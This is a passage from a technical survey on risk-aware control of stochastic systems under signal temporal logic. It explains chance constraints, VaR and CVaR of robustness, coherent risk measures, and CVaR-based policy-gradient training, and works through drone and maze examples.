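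The controller used an average of 2.51 kWh of fan energy. A robust controller, which plans for the worst disturbance within a fixed range, used 12.22 kWh, even though its range covered only one standard deviation on either side. A plan made once at the start used 1,337 kWh. Fan energy grows with the cube of the airflow, so wide margins use a lot of energy.

The objective probably contributed to the low consumption. It is meant to reward both mean robustness and low airflow, but the test replaces the mean of −ρ with an upper bound made of even powers of the gap between the room and reference temperatures. These ignore the sign of the gap, so the bound is smallest when the expected temperature equals the reference. Minimizing it pulls the room towards the limit instead of above it, and the chance constraint has to keep the temperature up. The test shows that a chance constraint can work with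 a low-energy objective, but it doesn't show what happens when a controller maximizes mean robustness.

### Planning inside a tube

The union bound fails in continuous time because dividing δ equally among infinitely many moments leaves zero for each. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid the division by bounding how far the system can stray from a planned trajectory over the whole run.

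The method first designs a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards the plan. It then calculates a tube around the plan that contains the actual trajectory with the required probability, for example 99.99 percent. Finally, it shrinks every goal region and enlarges every obstacle by the tube's radius, and searches for a noise-free trajectory that satisfies the tightened formula. If the radius is 0.4 metres, the plan must stay at least 0.4 metres from the zone and go at least 0.4 metres into any region it has to visit.

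If the robot stays inside the tube, it satisfies all the original predicates the plan relies on, so "or" and "eventually" need no share of δ. The method can still be conservative, because a run that leaves the tube may satisfy the formula anyway. It also requires a known bound on the noise strength.

Ma and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method had a higher satisfaction probability than the baselines and produced less conservative plans. A real four-legged robot also completed its task in all 50 trials, but at 95 percent confidence this only supports a satisfaction probability of about 94 percent or more. Confirming 99.99 percent by experiment would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so a guarantee that strong has to rely on the model.

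In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a simplified model of the system, called an abstraction, by dividing the state space into cells and calculating a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another. A policy that meets the required probability of success for every value in these ranges also meets it in the original system.

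Earlier methods of this kind produce a single policy, which leaves no freedom to save energy afterwards. Riccardi and colleagues instead certify a set of allowed inputs for each cell. Any policy that stays within these sets reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states with probability at least λ, which plays the role of 1 − δ. During the run, a predictive controller chooses the allowed input that minimizes control effort. In their running example, a car with random steering errors must reach a target area past obstacles with λ = 0.9 and as little control effort as possible. Across their benchmarks, the method used less control effort than certifying a single policy, but its guaranteed probability was slightly lower.

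### When no controller meets the constraint

A chance constraint can require a higher satisfaction probability than any controller can achieve. With a floor above 0.99, for example, none of A, B and C meets the constraint, so it can't be used to choose among them.

A planner can also fail to find a solution when one exists, because its margins are too wide. No path fits through a corridor 1 metre wide with a margin of 0.56 metres from each wall, but a margin of 0.33 metres leaves about a third of a metre. Before relaxing δ, a designer can therefore try dividing the allowance better or using feedback to reduce the spread.

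If a problem becomes unsolvable during a run, Farahani and colleagues stop the procedure. They suggest repeating the previous input and trying again at the next step as a practical alternative, but their theorem doesn't cover this. Riccardi and colleagues have a stronger fallback, because if their online problem has no solution, the controller can use any input from the certified set and the bound λ still holds. Reinforcement learning methods often turn the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier that changes during training.

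### When the noise model is wrong

The margin calculation is only as accurate as the distribution it assumes. If the actual standard deviation at step 16 is 0.3 metres instead of 0.2, a margin of 0.33 metres fails 13.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, nearly three times the intended rate. A margin of 0.56 metres fails 3.1 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent, twelve times the intended rate. Margins for very small values of δ are the most sensitive to this error because they depend on the far tail of the distribution.

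Sadigh and Kapoor's quadrotor example shows a related problem. The quadrotor must stay below a ceiling with probability 0.95 at each step, but this probability is calculated from its own beliefs about where the ceiling is. Its first estimate of the ceiling's height is too high, so its first plan goes through the real ceiling. New sensor readings correct the estimate, and the quadrotor replans and reaches its target. If it had followed the first plan, it would have crashed even though that plan satisfied the chance constraint.

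Better data can't always settle the shape of the distribution. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, therefore assume only that the mean and covariance of the noise are known. Their constraint on each predicate must hold for every distribution with those values. This replaces the factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) with

√((1 − δ)/δ)

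which is what Cantelli's inequality, used earlier to bound p from the mean and variance, gives when solved for the margin. For δ = 0.05 the factor is 4.36 instead of 1.645.

Farahani and colleagues also have a version for noise of unknown shape but known range. It uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random quantities can fall below its mean. If the wind never moves the drone more than 0.1 metres in one step, the margins at step 16 are:

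| Assumption about the wind | Margin for δ = 0.05 | Margin for δ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.33 m | 0.56 m |
| Known mean and variance only | 0.87 m | 3.99 m |
| Known mean and range, independent steps | 0.98 m | 1.38 m |
| Worst case within the range | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |

At δ = 0.05, knowing the variance is slightly more useful than knowing the range. But after the union bound divides δ among 20 steps, a planner given only the mean and variance needs a margin of almost 4 metres, more than twice the largest displacement the wind could cause. Safaoui and colleagues choose their feedback to keep the covariance small, partly because wide margins can leave the planner without a solution. Their guarantee fails if the assumed mean or covariance is wrong.

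## What do value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk of robustness reward?

A chance constraint limits how often a controller fails but not how badly. Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead measure the margins of the worst runs, and higher values of both are better. The designer chooses a risk level α, such as 0.10 for the worst 10 percent of runs. VaR is the margin at the edge of that group, and CVaR is the average margin within it.

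### The edge of the tail and its average

For α between 0 and 1, the definitions are

VaR_α(ρ) = the largest r for which P(ρ < r) ≤ α

CVaR_α(ρ) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_u(ρ) du

The integral covers the quantiles of ρ from the worst outcome to the edge of the tail. For the drone, sorting 100 typical flights gives the same result. B's ten worst flights are its one failure, at −6 metres, and nine successes at 0.1 metres. VaR is the value at the edge of the tail, 0.1 metres, and CVaR is the average of the ten flights, (−6 + 0.9)/10 = −0.51 metres.

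| Policy | Worst 10 flights in 100 | VaR | CVaR | Satisfaction probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 |
| B | one at −6.0, nine at +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.51 | 0.99 |
| C | four at −0.2, six at +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

VaR and CVaR both rank C first, although B succeeds more often. Only CVaR depends on how far B's failures go into the zone. If they went 600 metres in instead of 6, B's VaR would still be 0.1, but its CVaR would drop to about −60.

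CVaR must average exactly the worst fraction α of outcomes, even if that means counting only some of the flights that share a margin. Some papers define it more simply as the average of all outcomes beyond VaR. For B, that could mean every flight at or below 0.1 metres, with an average of 0.039, or only those strictly below, with an average of −6. These definitions agree when no single value of ρ has positive probability, which *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) assumes. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, also covers discrete distributions.

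Most of the literature measures risk on a cost, which for STL is Z = −ρ, so that lower is better. Many papers also state the level as β = 1 − α. The conversion is

VaR_α(ρ) = −VaR_β(−ρ) and CVaR_α(ρ) = −CVaR_β(−ρ)

For the capacitor circuit, Lindemann and colleagues give a VaR of −0.38 at level 0.9, which is +0.38 at α = 0.10 in the convention used here. Putting ρ rather than −ρ into a formula written for costs would average the best runs instead of the worst, giving +2.0 instead of −1.0 for A.

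### How the level changes the choice

As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome. The best policy therefore depends on α:

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Highest CVaR | Highest VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −1.00 | −6.00 | −0.20 | C | C |
| 0.02 | −1.00 | −2.95 | −0.20 | C | B |
| 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.51 | 0.28 | C | C |
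| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.44 | C | A |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.47 | A | A |
| 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.02 | 0.54 | A | A |

Once α exceeds a policy's failure rate, the tail contains all its failures and some successes. A's CVaR is then 2 − 0.36/α and C's is 0.6 − 0.032/α. The two are equal at α = 0.328/1.4, or about 0.234, and above that A has the higher CVaR. At that point A's worst flights include nearly as many 2-metre successes as failures, and the successes offset the incursions. Specifying CVaR without α therefore doesn't determine whether the preferred policy fails on 4 percent of flights or 12 percent.

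VaR is more erratic. As α rises, the policy with the highest VaR changes from C to B at 0.01, back to C at 0.04, and to A at 0.12. Each change happens when α passes a policy's failure rate, which makes that policy's VaR jump from its failure margin to its success margin.

CVaR at a low α rewards reliability far more than the mean does. If C failed on one more flight in 100, its successful flights would have to pass 0.16 metres further out to keep the same CVaR at α = 0.10, but only 0.008 metres further out to keep the same mean.

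But CVaR does not reflect some real improvements. A fails on 12 flights in 100, so its ten worst flights are all failures. Its CVaR stays at −1.0 if its failures drop from 12 to 10 or if its successes gain a wider margin. It rises only if the failures become less severe or their rate falls below 10 percent.

If ρ is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then at α = 0.10 VaR is μ − 1.28σ and CVaR is μ − 1.75σ. Of the two Gaussian policies compared earlier, the one with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 2 has a CVaR of about −1.5, and the one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a CVaR of about +0.12. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when losses are normally distributed and their mean is fixed, minimizing VaR, CVaR or variance selects the same investment portfolio. The choice of measure matters more when the tail is not Gaussian, as is the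 case for all three drone policies.

### Calculating CVaR without finding the tail first

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimize because a change to the controller also changes which runs are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid this with a formula that, written for ρ, is

CVaR_α(ρ) = max over c of { c − (1/α) · E[max(c − ρ, 0)] }

Here c is a trial value for the edge of the tail. The term max(c − ρ, 0) is the shortfall, which is how far a run's robustness falls below c, and it is zero for runs above c. The expectation averages the shortfall over all runs. Dividing by α converts this into an average over the worst fraction α, and the formula subtracts that average from c.

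For C at α = 0.10, four trial values give:

| c | Average shortfall | c − shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.008 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.432 | −3.32 |

The maximum, 0.28, is C's CVaR, and the c that achieves it, 0.6, is its VaR. Raising c by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε and the second by ε times P(ρ < c)/α. Raising c therefore helps as long as less than a fraction α of runs have robustness below c, and stops helping at VaR.

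A designer can maximize over the controller and c together, which gives the controller with the highest CVaR and also its VaR. With N simulated disturbances, the designer replaces the expectation with the average over the runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that for a portfolio the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves reliably even with many variables.

The same reduction works for planning the inputs of a linear system under an "always" formula with linear predicates. For each simulated disturbance, ρ is the smallest of several linear functions of the inputs, so a few linear inequalities can express the shortfall. The reduction fails for "or" and "eventually" because these take a maximum, so the problem is no longer convex in general.

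### What a non-negative CVaR guarantees

If CVaR at level α is zero or higher, at most a fraction α of runs have ρ < 0. If more than a fraction α had ρ < 0, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of negative margins, so its average, the CVaR, would be negative. By the same argument, if CVaR is strictly positive, less than a fraction α of runs have ρ ≤ 0, which includes the ambiguous case ρ = 0.

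VaR is non-negative exactly when P(ρ < 0) ≤ α, so requiring a non-negative VaR is the same as imposing a chance constraint with δ = α.

The converse fails for CVaR, since a policy can meet the chance constraint and still have a negative CVaR. B fails on only 1 percent of flights, well within the 10 percent that α = 0.10 allows. But its worst 10 percent of flights include one failure at −6 metres for every nine successes at 0.1 metres, so its CVaR is −0.51. A designer who requires a non-negative CVaR would therefore reject B. That is needlessly strict unless the depth of an incursion matters.

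The smallest α at which CVaR reaches zero is 0.18 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.053 for C. The satisfaction probability is at least one minus this α, which is 0.82 for A, 0.39 for B and about 0.95 for C. These bounds match the ones found earlier by dividing the mean by the largest possible margin, because every successful flight of a given policy has the same margin.

### Robustness risk as tolerated disturbance

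Lindemann and colleagues use tail measures to describe how large a disturbance a system can tolerate. They define the distance between two trajectories as the largest gap between them at any moment. A trajectory's distance to failure is its distance to the set of trajectories that violate the formula. The "STL robustness risk" is a risk measure, such as VaR or CVaR, applied to the negative of this distance. They first proposed it for discrete-time systems, as an alternative to the average robustness that Bartocci and colleagues had studied.

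In practice, they substitute the more easily computed ρ and call the result the approximate STL robustness risk. It is an upper bound on the exact risk for two reasons:

1. On every run, ρ is at most the distance to failure, so the cost −ρ is at least as high as the exact cost.
2. If one cost is at least as high as another on every run, a monotone risk measure gives it at least as high a risk. The mean, VaR and CVaR are all monotone.

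Using ρ can therefore overstate a system's risk but never understate it. Suppose a robot must be in one of two adjoining rooms, one from 0 to 1 metre and the other from 1 to 2 metres, and it stands in the doorway at 1 metre. Its margin in each room is 0, so ρ is 0, although the robot would have to move a metre to leave both rooms.

The exact version also assigns distance zero to every trajectory that violates the formula, however deep the violation, while the approximation uses ρ, which accounts for depth. If we count all the drone's failures as 0, CVaR at α = 0.10 is 0 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.36 for C. B's approximate value is much lower, at −0.51, because it includes the depth of B's 6-metre incursions. A designer who wants to penalize deep failures therefore needs the approximation, even if the exact distance can be computed. With the exact distance, CVaR can't be negative, and only a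 strictly positive value gives any information about the failure rate.

Measuring robustness as a distance lets us compare VaR and CVaR with physical errors. If VaR at level α is r > 0, any error that moves every trajectory by less than r at each moment leaves the failure probability at or below α. C's VaR at α = 0.10 is 0.6 metres, so the earlier map error of 0.15 metres can't push its failure rate above 10 percent. B's VaR is only 0.1 metres, which is too small to guarantee the same for B. CVaR gives a similar guarantee. C's CVaR is 0.28 metres, so it stays non-negative under any shift of up to 0.28 metres.

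For the capacitor circuit with an uncertain initial voltage, Lindemann and colleagues suggest interpreting the VaR of 0.38 volts as a tolerance: with a probability of at least 0.9, the voltage can be up to 0.38 volts higher at every moment without violating the formula. An error in the starting voltage shrinks as the capacitor discharges, so the circuit tolerates an initial error much larger than 0.38 volts. About 90 percent of circuits would still meet the requirement if they started at 8 volts instead of 5. But in an unstable system, a small initial error can grow beyond the tolerated margin. The guarantee concerns how far the trajectory moves, so a designer has to work out separately how much wind or sensor error would move it that far.

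### Risk on the whole formula or on each predicate

Other methods measure the risk of each predicate at each time step before combining them. In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, the risk of violating "φ and ψ" is the larger of the two risks, and the risk of violating "φ or ψ" is the smaller. Similarly, "always" takes the largest risk over the time steps it covers, and "eventually" takes the smallest.

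Calculating the CVaR at each step before combining the steps makes "always" look safer than it is, as chance constraints on each step do. Suppose that over 20 steps, the drone's margin at each step is −1 metre on 1 flight in 100 and +1 otherwise, and that no flight fails at more than one step. At α = 0.05, the CVaR at every step is (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6, so the combined value is also 0.6. But 20 flights in 100 fail at some step, so the CVaR of ρ for the whole flight is −1.

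For "or", the error is in the opposite direction, as with the car turning at a red light. Each alternative can be too risky by itself even if every run satisfies at least one of them.

Risk limits make planning easier when the predicates and dynamics are linear. Each limit becomes a margin on the average trajectory, as a chance constraint does, so an existing STL planner can solve the problem. The 2020 paper tested this on two simulated agents that had to avoid a square obstacle and stay close together while one of them reached a goal. The planner used only the mean and variance of the disturbance. It kept three standard deviations from the obstacle and one from the edges of the goal, for allowed violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The agent reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 16 when the planner ignored the disturbance.

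The planner stopped widening the margins after one second to limit the effect of growing uncertainty, so the calculated guarantee doesn't cover later constraints. The comparison shows that accounting for noise helps, but it doesn't test predicate-level risk against risk on the whole formula.

Measuring each predicate separately also lets a designer use different risk measures for different requirements. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic*, count a predicate as true if its risk is below a chosen threshold. In their example, a robot has uncertain estimates of the positions of two goal regions and two obstacles. It must reach a goal region with probability at least 0.8, which is a VaR condition. For each obstacle, the average clearance over the worst 10 percent of possible positions must be non-negative, which is a CVaR condition.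 This division makes sense if it doesn't matter how far the robot misses a goal by, but a deeper collision does more damage.

### The case for coherent measures

Which risk measures are reasonable at all? Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, answer with a thought experiment borrowed from finance. An imaginary agency certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The risk R(Z) is the size of the deposit for a random cost Z. They propose six axioms for it:

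| Axiom | Condition | Reading as a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome | a robot that always costs less needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c | a certain extra cost raises the deposit by that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | R(kZ) = k·R(Z) for k ≥ 0 | changing the currency changes only the units |
| Subadditivity | R(Z + Z′) ≤ R(Z) + R(Z′) | two robots together need no more than two separate deposits |
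| Comonotone additivity | R(Z + Z′) = R(Z) + R(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | robots that fail together earn no discount |
| Law invariance | R(Z) = R(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | only the costs and their probabilities matter |

A risk measure that satisfies the first four properties is coherent. CVaR, the mean and the worst case satisfy all six. Entropic risk, the measure underlying exponential rewards, fails positive homogeneity, so changing the units from metres to feet could change which policy is optimal.

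VaR fails only one of the axioms for a coherent risk measure, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of a combined loss not exceed the sum of the separate risks. Suppose each of two drones independently has a 4 percent chance of needing a $1,000 repair. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each is $0, because the chance of a repair is below 5 percent. But the chance of at least one repair is 7.8 percent, so the VaR for the pair is $1,000. The CVaR is $800 for each drone and about $1,030 for the pair, which is less than the $1,600 sum.

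Majumdar and Pavone give a more drastic example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰ with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so minimizing VaR selects the second despite its 0.2 probability of a catastrophic cost. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking regulation, acted on such concerns by replacing VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

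Penalizing variance can also make a worse controller look better. If a controller's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, its mean plus variance is 3.75. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces this to about 3.44, even though no outcome improves. This violates monotonicity, which is a serious flaw by itself. Majumdar and Pavone conclude that the mean-variance measure meets only law invariance, but it also meets translation invariance, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

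Every coherent measure is also the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the original probabilities by at most 1/α. At α = 0.10, this allows C's failure probability to rise from 0.04 to 0.40. C's mean robustness would then be 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, which is its CVaR. Maximizing CVaR therefore protects against a model that underestimates the probability of failure by up to a factor of ten.

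Measures that meet all six axioms are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. C has a higher CVaR than B at every α, so every such measure ranks C above B if −ρ is the cost. The axioms allow either ranking of A and C, depending on how much weight the measure gives to levels above 0.234.

Decisions based on CVaR can still be inconsistent over the course of a task. Suppose the drone takes a narrow route on half of all days, always with a margin of 0.1 metres. On the other days it takes an open route, where the margin is −0.9 metres on 5 percent of flights and 1.1 metres otherwise. At α = 0.10, the CVaR is 0.1 on each route, so a designer who requires a non-negative CVaR would accept the policy once the day's route is known. But over all days, the worst tenth of flights has an average margin of −0.15 metres, so the designer would reject the same policy before knowing the route.

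As a remedy, Majumdar and Pavone apply the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. They acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the whole run.

### Margins are not harms

The deposit argument depends on costs being measured in money, which Majumdar and Pavone state as a separate axiom. STL robustness is usually measured in metres, degrees or volts. A 6-metre incursion is not necessarily thirty times as harmful as a 20-centimetre one, and another metre of clearance may bring no benefit to a drone already far from the zone.

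Lindemann and colleagues allow for this by applying an increasing cost function to −ρ before measuring risk. The approximate risk remains an upper bound, because an increasing function preserves the inequality on every run. Suppose every incursion incurs a fine of $10,000 plus $1,000 for each metre of depth, and a successful flight costs nothing:

| Policy | Cost of one failure | Expected cost per flight | CVaR of cost, α = 0.10 |
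|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11,000 | $1,320 | $11,000 |
| B | $16,000 | $160 | $1,600 |
| C | $10,200 | $408 | $4,080 |

B now has the lowest risk, and it stays below C whenever the fixed part of the fine exceeds about $1,730. C therefore had the better CVaR earlier because harm was treated as proportional to depth, and a designer who considers crossing the border the main harm has good reason to reject that ranking. VaR no longer distinguishes B from C at these prices, because the VaR of cost at α = 0.10 is $0 for both.

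With realistic costs, CVaR and expected cost rank the controllers in this example in the same order, and for B and C the CVaR is exactly ten times the expected cost, so one might ask why a designer needs CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone argue that adjusting a cost function until its expected value produces cautious behaviour can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. The better reason to use CVaR here is uncertainty about the probabilities. An operator who trusts the failure rates and can afford the occasional fine could reasonably minimize the expected cost.

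The axioms about adding costs are also less convincing for STL. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity applies to low-level control, such as a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because the robot can't do these tasks separately. An STL formula combines requirements by taking the smallest margin instead of adding them, which further weakens the analogy with two deposits.

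### Mixing metres and minutes

When a risk measure is applied to ρ, the ranking of controllers can still depend on the choice of units, because ρ is a minimum over margins measured in different units. In the earlier example with a deadline, A always arrives half a minute early and C 3 minutes early. If spare time is measured in minutes, A's successes score 0.5, and its CVaR at α = 0.25 is −0.22, below C's 0.47. If it is measured in seconds, A's CVaR is 0.56 and A ranks first. Positive homogeneity doesn't prevent this, since it only covers changes that multiply every margin by the same factor.

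At α = 0.10, the time unit does not affect this comparison, because A's ten worst flights are all incursions. But the unit matters a great deal when a failure is a late arrival. A flight that is 30 seconds late scores −0.5 in minutes and −30 in seconds. One such flight in 100 contributes −0.05 to the CVaR at α = 0.10 if time is measured in minutes, but −3 if it is measured in seconds, which is enough to outweigh everything the drone does near the zone.

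One remedy is to divide each margin by the error it should withstand, for instance 0.5 metres for position and 1 minute for timing. A robustness of 1 then means that the run can tolerate exactly the chosen error in any one requirement. This is consistent with interpreting robustness as the disturbance a run can tolerate, which also depends on how the designer measures the distance between trajectories. Choosing the scales still takes judgement, but engineers can check them against sensor data and timetables.

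Another remedy is to set a separate risk limit for each predicate, as in the example with goals and obstacles. This avoids combining metres and minutes in one number but loses the guarantee for the whole run. A designer could instead convert each margin into money before taking the minimum. However, the minimum counts only the costliest violation, so when a drone enters the zone and also arrives late, it leaves out the smaller cost.

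## How can a controller be trained to avoid rare bad failures?

A controller that fails once in 100 runs gives a learning algorithm few failures to learn from, and CVaR depends heavily on those few. Training for CVaR therefore requires learning more from each failure or producing more failures. The difficulty is clearest in policy-gradient methods, which reduce each run to a single weight.

### Which runs carry a signal

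The policy gradient has the same form for mean robustness, satisfaction probability and CVaR. It is the average over runs of a weight w times ∇ log P_θ(run), where P_θ(run) is the probability of the run under the current policy. Following the gradient makes the actions in a run more likely if w is positive and less likely if w is negative.

| Objective | Weight w of a run |
|---|---|
| Mean robustness | ρ − b |
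| Satisfaction probability p | 1{ρ > 0} − b |
| CVaR at level α | (ρ − VaR)/α if ρ is below VaR, otherwise 0 |

For the first two objectives, any constant b gives the same gradient on average, and the batch's average score is a common choice because it reduces noise. The CVaR weight follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the trial value c held at VaR. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the same weight by differentiating the average over the tail.

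A typical batch of 100 drone flights with α = 0.05 gives these weights, with the success weight first and the failure weight second:

| Policy | Failures | Mean robustness | Satisfaction probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +0.36, −2.64 | +0.12, −0.88 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1 | +0.061, −6.039 | +0.01, −0.99 | 0, −122 |
| C | 4 | +0.032, −0.768 | +0.04, −0.96 | 0, −16 |

Every flight contributes to the first two gradients. Only the five worst enter the CVaR gradient, and the fifth worst has a weight of zero because it is the estimate of VaR. So at most four flights in 100 change the policy. For B, only one flight changes the policy, with a weight of −122, and the 37 percent of batches without a failure leave it unchanged.

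The CVaR gradient for A is zero. Its five worst flights all have ρ = −1, which is also the VaR, so every weight is zero. If the failures varied in depth, the gradient would at least reduce the deepest ones.

### Sampling the worst runs

Tamar and colleagues turn the formula into a training algorithm. Each update has three steps:

1. Simulate N runs with the current policy.
2. Sort them by score and take the one at position αN from the bottom as the estimate of VaR.
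3. Weight the runs below it as in the table, average, and adjust the policy in that direction.

The algorithm subtracts VaR because applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs alone can make the actions in those runs more likely. This happens, for example, when the five worst flights in a batch have margins between 1.0 and 1.4 metres, because their scores are all positive. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from leaving out VaR is arbitrarily large. With VaR subtracted, no weight is positive, so the algorithm learns only by making bad runs less likely.

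The estimate is still biased, because the batch gives only an approximate VaR. About 37 percent of C's batches contain five or more failures. In those batches, the estimated VaR is −0.2 instead of 0.6, and the update is zero although the exact gradient is not. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N and that training converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow.

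Their proofs assume that scores vary continuously, which is not true of policies A, B and C or of agents on a grid. They suggest adding a little random noise to discrete scores. For policy A, this would produce a gradient in the right direction, but only about as large as the noise.

They tested the method on Tetris, using game scores instead of STL robustness. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could score more by letting lines build up, at the risk of ending the game early. The CVaR learner and an ordinary policy gradient started from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR learner used α = 0.05 and played 1,000 games per update, of which only the lowest-scoring 50 or so counted. After training, it had a lower average score than the ordinary learner but a higher CVaR, and it was less likely to build the deep gaps that can earn many points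 or end a game.

Smaller values of α need importance sampling, in which the simulator produces bad conditions more often than they really occur and the algorithm corrects for this. If the simulator made B's failures 20 times as frequent, 100 flights would contain about 20 of them. Each would count for a twentieth of its usual weight, so the gradient estimate would have the same average but vary much less between batches. In a Tetris test with α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only two games per update would enter the estimate without importance sampling. Using it made training more than twice as fast.

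Other papers from the same year used similar gradients. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, combined the mean with CVaR and tested their algorithms on a problem of deciding when to stop. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) put CVaR in a constraint and also used importance sampling.

### Blindness to success

CVaR training can stall completely, as it does for policy A. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success", because an algorithm that uses only the worst runs ignores the good runs from which it could learn a better strategy.

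The cause is a tail barrier, a group of worst runs that all have the same score. If the barrier covers a fraction β of runs and β is greater than α, the gradient is zero. An update then happens only when a batch contains unusually few bad runs. With N runs per batch, the probability of this happening within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance that any of a million batches produces an update is below 10⁻⁷. Policy A has a narrower barrier, with β = 0.12. In batches of 100 flights, about one batch in 190 has fewer than five failures and so produces an update. With 400 flights per batch, the chance that a batch produces an update falls below one in a million, so larger batches make the stall worse.

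Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the highest average return, but a longer path around the zone has the highest CVaR at α = 0.05.

In the worst 5 percent of episodes, an agent that takes the short path loses about 76 points on average. An agent that never reaches the target loses only 32, so it does better by CVaR. Early in training, about 90 percent of runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and they all have the same low return. The CVaR gradient uses only the worst runs, so it never includes the rare run that takes the long path and scores well.

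A remedy called CeSoR has two parts. The first is a soft risk level α′, which starts at 1 and gradually falls to α. For the drone, α′ = 0.2 gives A's failures a weight of −15 instead of zero, so A can learn to fail less often. The barrier returns if α′ falls below the current failure rate, so α′ should probably not fall faster than the policy improves.

The second part chooses difficult training conditions, such as a high probability of meeting the guard, and adjusts them as the policy changes. Training then keeps covering risky situations, while the soft risk level allows it to include episodes that handle them successfully. If every sample came from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would be at most α times its usual value. The method requires control over the training conditions, which a simulator usually provides.

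CeSoR learned faster than standard CVaR training in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, and achieved a higher mean and CVaR. In the maze, it found the long path, while standard CVaR training failed. In the driving example, the agent trained on the mean had an accident, the standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the car in front, and CeSoR kept a safe distance without falling as far behind. All three tests used ordinary returns.

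Training on robustness, ρ, can stall in the same way. On a grid, ρ takes only a few values, and many failed runs share one of them. Clipping ρ can also cause a stall, because it gives every failure below the clipping threshold the same score.

### What the controller has to remember

Q-learning relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task and gives each state a value that does not depend on how the system got there. This fails for the CVaR of a whole run because the best action can depend on the margins so far and on the threshold that defines the tail.

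In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, maximizing CVaR for a fixed threshold c means minimizing the expected shortfall max(c − ρ, 0), an ordinary expected cost evaluated at the end of the run. For an "always" formula, ρ is the lowest margin of the run, so the state must also include the lowest margin so far.

Suppose the drone must choose between two routes halfway through a flight. The steady route has a margin of 0.1 metres. The risky route has a margin of 0.6 metres on 90% of flights and −0.4 metres on the other 10%.

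| Lowest margin so far | Threshold c | Shortfall, steady route | Shortfall, risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | risky |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | steady |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | steady |

The drone's position and remaining time are the same in every row. In the second row, the flight already has a margin of 0.1, so the steady route can't lower it and the risky route can't raise it. In the third row, a margin of 0.1 is enough to avoid any shortfall.

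To find the policy with the best CVaR, the designer chooses a threshold c, finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall S below c, and calculates c − S/α. The designer then repeats this for other values of c and keeps the policy with the highest result. The designer can instead add c to the state, so that one calculation covers every threshold. The state must also include the highest margin so far for an "eventually" formula, and recent history as well for nested formulas.

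According to Tamar and colleagues, Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that, for ordinary returns, adding a function of the accumulated reward to the state is enough under certain conditions. This also applies to "always" formulas in STL, because the step rewards described earlier add up to the robustness so far.

Accumulated reward is usually continuous, so including it in the state considerably increases the number of states. Tamar and colleagues left it out when they trained a controller for Tetris and still got sensible behaviour, although their policy may not have been the best possible.

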